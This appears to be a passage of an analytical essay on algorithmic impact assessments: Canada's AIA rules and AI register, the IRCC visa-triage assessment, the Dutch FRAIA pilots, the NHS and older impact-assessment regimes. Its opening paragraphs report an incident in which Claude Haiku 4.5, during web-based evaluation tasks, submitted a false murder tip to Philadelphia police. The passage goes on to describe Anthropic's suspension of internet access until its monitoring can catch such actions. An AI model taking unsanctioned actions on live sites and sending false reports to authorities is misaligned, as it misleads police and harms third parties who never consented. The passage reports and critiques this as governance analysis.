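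In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police did not know until Anthropic told them in October. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

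Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all its evaluations, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the company must confirm that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" before it restores access. In a risk register, this would count as avoiding the risk until a control has been verified. This condition is better than a fixed date, which could arrive before the monitoring works.

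The harm so far was small, but there were still reasons to suspend access. Anthropic did not discover the July tip for more than two months, so it could not be sure how many similar actions it had missed. The police and the owners of the other websites had also never agreed to take part in Anthropic's tests.

The decision has three weaknesses. Anthropic itself judges whether the monitoring is good enough, although outsiders bear part of the risk if that judgment is wrong. A model tested offline may also behave differently on live websites, so some faults could first appear when customers use it. Realistic copies of websites would reduce that problem, but they cannot include everything a model might find on the open internet. Finally, the suspension covers only evaluations, while some of the reported actions took place during other internal work, where Anthropic still needs tested controls.

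## Whether assessments change what organisations do

Assessing a triage tool takes a lot of a hospital's staff time, and patients benefit only if the assessment leads the hospital to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as changing, delaying or abandoning the tool. Few researchers have studied whether assessments have this effect. Most studies describe what organisations wrote or what participants thought of the process, which is easier to find out than what would have happened without an assessment.

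### What could make an organisation act

An assessment can change what an organisation does without outside pressure, because the people who build a system may notice a problem while answering a question and fix it before anyone else reads the answer. An organisation that notices a problem but would rather not pay to fix it is more likely to act if somebody outside the project can see the assessment or has power over the result.

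Publishing an assessment lets outsiders compare an organisation's promises with its conduct. Suppose a hospital reported that its tool misses urgent patients twice as often among people who speak another language at home as among other patients. A year later, a patients' group could ask whether the gap had narrowed. This works only if someone reads the assessment and the hospital cares about criticism.

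Peer review ensures that at least one person with relevant expertise reads the assessment. A reviewer might ask for the evidence that nurses catch 80% of the tool's misses. But reviewers usually only advise, so the hospital could launch the tool anyway.

After the UK regulator challenged Snap's assessments of My AI, the company wrote a fuller assessment, restored a warning to users and let parents switch the chatbot off. This is unusually good evidence that outside pressure can change a product as well as its assessment, although teenagers had already been using the chatbot for months.

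An assessment has the most direct effect when it reaches someone who is able and willing to stop the project, as Amsterdam's city government was with its welfare model. That person is freer to stop it if the assessment arrives early. A medical director who reads the assessment after signing a five-year contract can still refuse to launch the tool, but refusing will cost the hospital far more than it would have before signing.

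### Canada's rules on publication and peer review

Canadian federal departments must publish the AIA and the findings of any required peer review before they launch a system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces this rule to amendments of April 2023. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, had listed both peer review and the timing of publication among the scheme's problems.

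Peer review is compulsory from Level II upwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The department commissions the review itself. The reviewer checks the AIA and its supporting documents for content integrity, technical soundness and ethical considerations (Government of Canada, 2025). The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* prompts reviewers to say whether the answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level.

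A reviewer who finds such a discrepancy could move a system to a level with stricter duties. However, the level depends on the department's own answers, so a system that the department wrongly places at Level I never has to go to a reviewer. The federal model for sorting unemployment benefit claims was at Level I, so the rules did not require an outside expert to read the contradictory answers on its form.

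The Government of Canada says departments must also review, approve and update their published AIAs on a schedule. In principle, readers can then follow how a system and its risks change, if the department keeps earlier versions online.

Two officials responsible for the Canadian AIA told the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that assessments are better when lawyers and subject specialists work on them alongside computer scientists. The group's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that earlier assessments often came from IT departments. The officials were giving their impression and did not measure quality, but their view is plausible because the form covers both software and people's rights.

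### Few published assessments

According to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, the Globe and Mail reported in February 2021 that the government had received only one AIA, from the Treasury Board itself. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 AIAs that departments had published by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department.

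In November 2025 the federal government released its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and coded how each described the system's data, its role in decisions and the discretion left to staff. The paper reports that few entries showed a completed AIA. It also cites a separate count by researchers at Western University, who found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

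The ratio of 22 assessments to 409 systems, about 5%, is not a compliance rate, because the counts are 15 months apart and many of the 409 systems probably did not need an AIA. About 86% are for government employees, including tools for translation, coding and searching documents. Across the whole register, 44% of the systems were still in development. The register also covers the Canada Revenue Agency, which is not subject to the directive.

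A system is not exempt just because only staff use it. One system in the register highlights "essential details" for officers who decide whether an employer may hire a temporary foreign worker. Such a tool can affect someone's legal interests even though the public never uses it. Calculating a compliance rate would require applying the directive's five tests to each system in the register, and many entries are too brief for that. Das and colleagues found that about a quarter of entries did not specify what data the system used.

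The register is also incomplete. Only 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies appear in it. Chinook, which the immigration department has used since 2018 to summarise visa applications for officers, is not listed under that name. The department maintains that Chinook is a spreadsheet tool and not AI. According to the OECD, the register is an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves. It is therefore a poor independent check on which systems departments have failed to assess.

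In a December 2023 answer to a parliamentary inquiry, the immigration department (IRCC) stated that nobody had found it in breach of the directive, that it had a perfect score on the government's internal compliance questions, and that it had published more AIAs than any other department (*CIMM*, 2023). Even if true, these claims do not show that an assessment made any visa decision fairer.

### Canada's visa triage system

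Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published both an AIA and a peer review of the system that sorts overseas visitor visa applications into tiers by complexity. The system can approve the eligibility of some routine applications by itself, but it cannot refuse any. An officer screens every application for admissibility and makes the final decision, without being told the rules behind the sorting.

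In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026) compared these two documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and then read the groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160.

| Subject | In the department's documents | In applicants' discussions |
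|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | Level II overall, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms | Parents unable to visit a pregnant daughter, a job offer with a deadline |
| Waiting | Automation makes routine approvals quicker | Attempts to predict waits of 270 to 400 days |
| How the system decides | A decision tree, which specialists find easy to interpret | Guesses about how much money in the bank is enough |
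| Nationality | Bias testing that refers to gender, with little on nationality | Questions about whether a passport or an American visa speeds things up |

The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. Its reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", endorsed retraining the model every three months, and recommended experiments with more complex kinds of model. IRCC kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. The review therefore had some value, because it led the department to publicly explain a technical choice. However, it mainly covered the modelling, not how officers reach decisions.

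Das and colleagues argue that the AIA fails to treat time as a source of harm. Sorting applications may mostly benefit routine ones, which can be approved automatically, while complicated ones still wait. The triage tool likewise lengthens the wait for patients it puts behind others. The form has little room for such detail, since only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer.

The Reddit posts cannot show that the system caused any particular delay or refusal. Officers make the refusals, staff shortages can cause delays, and applicants do not know how the system sorted their cases. People who post on Reddit may also have had more trouble than most. The study is much better evidence that the published documents did not answer applicants' questions, since people who found clear answers there would have had less reason to guess.

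### The Dutch pilots

The Dutch government tried a more conversational method, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University developed in 2021. It is a set of questions that staff with different jobs discuss as a group. In 2023 the university and Rijks ICT Gilde, a team of government technology specialists, guided 15 organisations through it, including municipalities, two provinces, the tax authority and the military police. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

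The standard process took five hours, usually over two or three days, with three to twenty people at each session. Participants who had been sceptical said they were pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions about the algorithm, and external developers also found the sessions instructive. One organisation said the process had revealed things it needed to act on, including some outside the project.

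In some pilots, the group found no effect on fundamental rights but raised ethical problems so serious that the organisation had to review the case with the people responsible for it. This is the most concrete sign that the assessments changed something. Straatman and colleagues do not report how many organisations altered or dropped an algorithm as a result. The university's supervisors usually had no access to the completed documents, and the evaluation took place shortly after the sessions, too soon for most organisations to have rebuilt anything.

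Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already developed or put into use, so the group mostly checked earlier choices. Some organisations had not decided who would receive the completed document or whether it would inform a decision. Participants can still learn from an assessment that has no recipient, but nobody has to respond to it.

The organisations had also volunteered, which Straatman and colleagues acknowledge may have made the feedback more positive and kept out the most controversial algorithms. The ministry first invited only municipalities, received too few applications, and still struggled to find participants after opening the pilots to other public bodies. The university was evaluating a method it had written, and the project's aims included promoting that method. The practical complaints are more convincing than the praise because the evaluators had less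 reason to exaggerate them.

### Companies, the NHS and San José

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* describes 107 assessments that Ashar, Ginena and colleagues conducted with people who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large online platform. This is about seven times the number of Dutch pilots, and it shows that a company can assess many systems. They studied practitioners' challenges and needs, so their work is better evidence about how to run an assessment than about whether users benefited.

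In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, worked with the NHS AI Lab to design and try out an AIA for healthcare. In its proposed process, developers who wanted access to NHS medical images would think through possible harms and then discuss them with patients and members of the public. The committee that controlled the images would consider the assessment when deciding on access. This design addresses a weakness of the Dutch pilots, because the committee receiving the assessment can refuse developers the images they need.

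The work gave the NHS a detailed procedure, but having a procedure does not show that a committee will refuse weak applications or that the resulting products will be safer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* calls AIAs a useful tool for accountability and sets out what to consider before using them more widely. The institute helped design the process, so its favourable view needs independent support.

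In San José, California, a 2025 community assessment examined the city's computer vision pilot. Officials can learn from residents through a project like this, but a single city's pilot cannot show how the city would have used its cameras without consulting residents.

### Older kinds of impact assessment

Experience with environmental assessment goes back more than fifty years. American law requires federal agencies to study a project's effects, but not to choose the least harmful option. In Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency can therefore predict serious damage, document it properly and go ahead with the project, which helps explain the mixed record that Watkins and colleagues describe.

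Much of the law's influence has come from the courts. Opponents can ask a judge to halt a project until the agency fixes an inadequate study, so agencies have reason to take objections seriously when a delay would be expensive. But opponents can also use this power to delay useful projects, and agencies may write very long studies to protect themselves. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about how much they need to study. AI Now's original proposal for algorithmic assessments included a similar way to go to court.

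Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) offers a rare comparison of two organisations under the same legal duty. The US State Department and Department of Homeland Security both had to carry out privacy impact assessments of their plans to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department gave privacy little attention in its assessment of electronic passports, while Homeland Security examined its own programme much more thoroughly. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise, standing within the department and some independence. Two cases cannot prove that explanation, but they show that a legal duty alone is not enough to produce a serious assessment.

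In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock (2008) reviewed research on regulatory impact assessments, in which officials estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. They found little evidence of a substantial positive effect. Much of the analysis was poor and politics often decided the outcome, so they did not conclude that it was useless. Poor analysis and politics are also problems for AI assessments.

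Timing matters in all these fields because a system is easier to change before it is built. A designer can leave patients' addresses out of a triage tool while planning it. Once the supplier has trained the tool on addresses, removing them means retraining and retesting it, and managers who have already announced a launch date will want a good reason to delay.

### The main criticisms

Self-assessment is the most obvious target for criticism, because the organisation that wants the system answers the questions. In Canada, it also commissions the reviewer. The usual reply is that outsiders know too little. They could not say, for example, how many nurses work at the desk after midnight. That is a good reason for the hospital to write the first draft, but not for it to make the final decision. Someone outside should be able to demand the evidence, even for systems the organisation rated as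 low-risk. A regulator could check a random sample of these systems at a modest cost.

Critics also call assessments a formality. Evidence from Canada supports this, as officials there justified several answers about the benefits model with the same irrelevant paragraph. The Dutch evaluators also warned that organisations could treat the FRAIA as a "checkbox". Defenders can point out that even a dull form makes somebody consider a question they might have skipped, and that the Dutch discussions changed sceptics' minds. The criticism is fair when an organisation can give any answer without consequences, but weaker when each answer needs evidence and a bad one can delay the launch.

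Organisations that assess a system late can change little about it, but if they assess it early they have to guess. One external developer in the Dutch pilots complained of a "catch-22", because many details are not clear enough at the start to answer the questions properly. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports that Microsoft's internal standard nevertheless calls for a review before development begins. Canada's approach is to assess a system at the start of the design phase and again before production. This seems right as long as the first round covers what people can know early, such as whether the system is needed and who could be hurt, and the second uses test results.

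The time and money required are a more serious objection for small organisations. A five-hour FRAIA with the four to eight participants that Straatman and colleagues recommend takes 20 to 40 hours of staff time. Preparation, follow-up and the developer's fees are extra. A large hospital can spare these resources to assess a triage tool that sorts 60,000 patients a year. A small town with one clerk who understands its software may be unable to staff the meeting.

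Straatman and colleagues suggest a quick scan to decide which systems need the full process, a government-wide pool of supervisors, and letting municipalities with the same algorithm share some of the work. Most of their participants also wanted the FRAIA merged with the data protection impact assessment, since many questions overlap. Sharing suits the technical sections best, because two towns can use the same software on very different residents. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues that public participation needs extra funding and that checking assessments early can avoid the costs of harm and scandal. This could well be true, but the town that pays for the assessment may not benefit from the saving if someone else would have borne those costs.

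Finally, affected people often cannot use what organisations disclose. Learning that the model is a decision tree does not tell a visa applicant why an officer refused her. Publication does help other readers. Das and colleagues could criticise the visa assessment in detail because IRCC had published it. Bélanger and Bergevin-Estable (2025), in *Revisiting ‘who gets in’*, explain that transparency about these immigration systems was optional from 2015 through 2021, which is partly why they had to gather data through access-to-information requests.

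Applicants need other things, such as specific reasons for a refusal, waiting times for each tier and someone to complain to. CECU also wants people to be able to challenge the results of a fundamental rights impact assessment, and to hold a deployer to account if its system does not follow the recommendations. IRCC might reasonably worry that dishonest applicants would use precise thresholds to decide what to write, but Das and colleagues note that applicants who guess what officers want may also misrepresent their circumstances, and that checking such applications can slow down everyone else's.

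### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares similar systems with and without an assessment, so it is hard to tell whether the assessment led to a change or the organisation would have made it anyway. For example, if the hospital lowered its cut-off after the assessors reported 300 missed patients, the supplier might already have been planning that change. Careful organisations are also more likely both to assess their systems and to build them well, so simply comparing organisations that volunteer for assessment with those that don't would make assessments look more effective than they are.

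An easy improvement would be for each organisation to write down its plan before the assessment starts, then list afterwards what it changed and why. The hospital might record that it had intended to launch in March with no interpreter, and that it delayed until May to hire one because of the gap between groups A and B. These records would be far more informative than asking participants whether they found the process useful, though they would not prove what caused the change.

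A government could get better evidence by phasing in a new duty. It could choose at random which hospitals must assess their triage tools in the first year and which in the second, then compare the two groups before the second group starts. If 20% of projects change substantially without an assessment and 40% do with one, researchers would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By August 2024, Canada had published about a quarter as many AIAs as one group would need.

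Researchers could also use Canada's scoring to compare what happened to systems just below and just above the boundary between Levels I and II. The two groups are probably much alike, but only systems above the boundary need peer review. The numbers are small, however, and scores near the boundary may be unreliable. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* notes that the online questionnaire calculates the score as officials fill it in. A department could therefore see that it was about to cross the boundary and reconsider an answer. An unusual cluster of systems just below the boundary would suggest that this was happening, and would itself be evidence of how departments respond to the assessment.

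Researchers would also have to choose what to count. Changes to a system are the easiest to record, but a change can do harm, like the hypothetical security filter that deletes urgent requests from referral letters. Counting cancelled projects is no better, because some of them would have helped people. For the triage tool, researchers would need to compare how many urgent patients in each group still wait too long after the nurse has reviewed the labels. Hospitals can get that number only by following up the patients they told to wait. Hospitals that have not yet done an assessment would have to do this too, although they have the least reason to.
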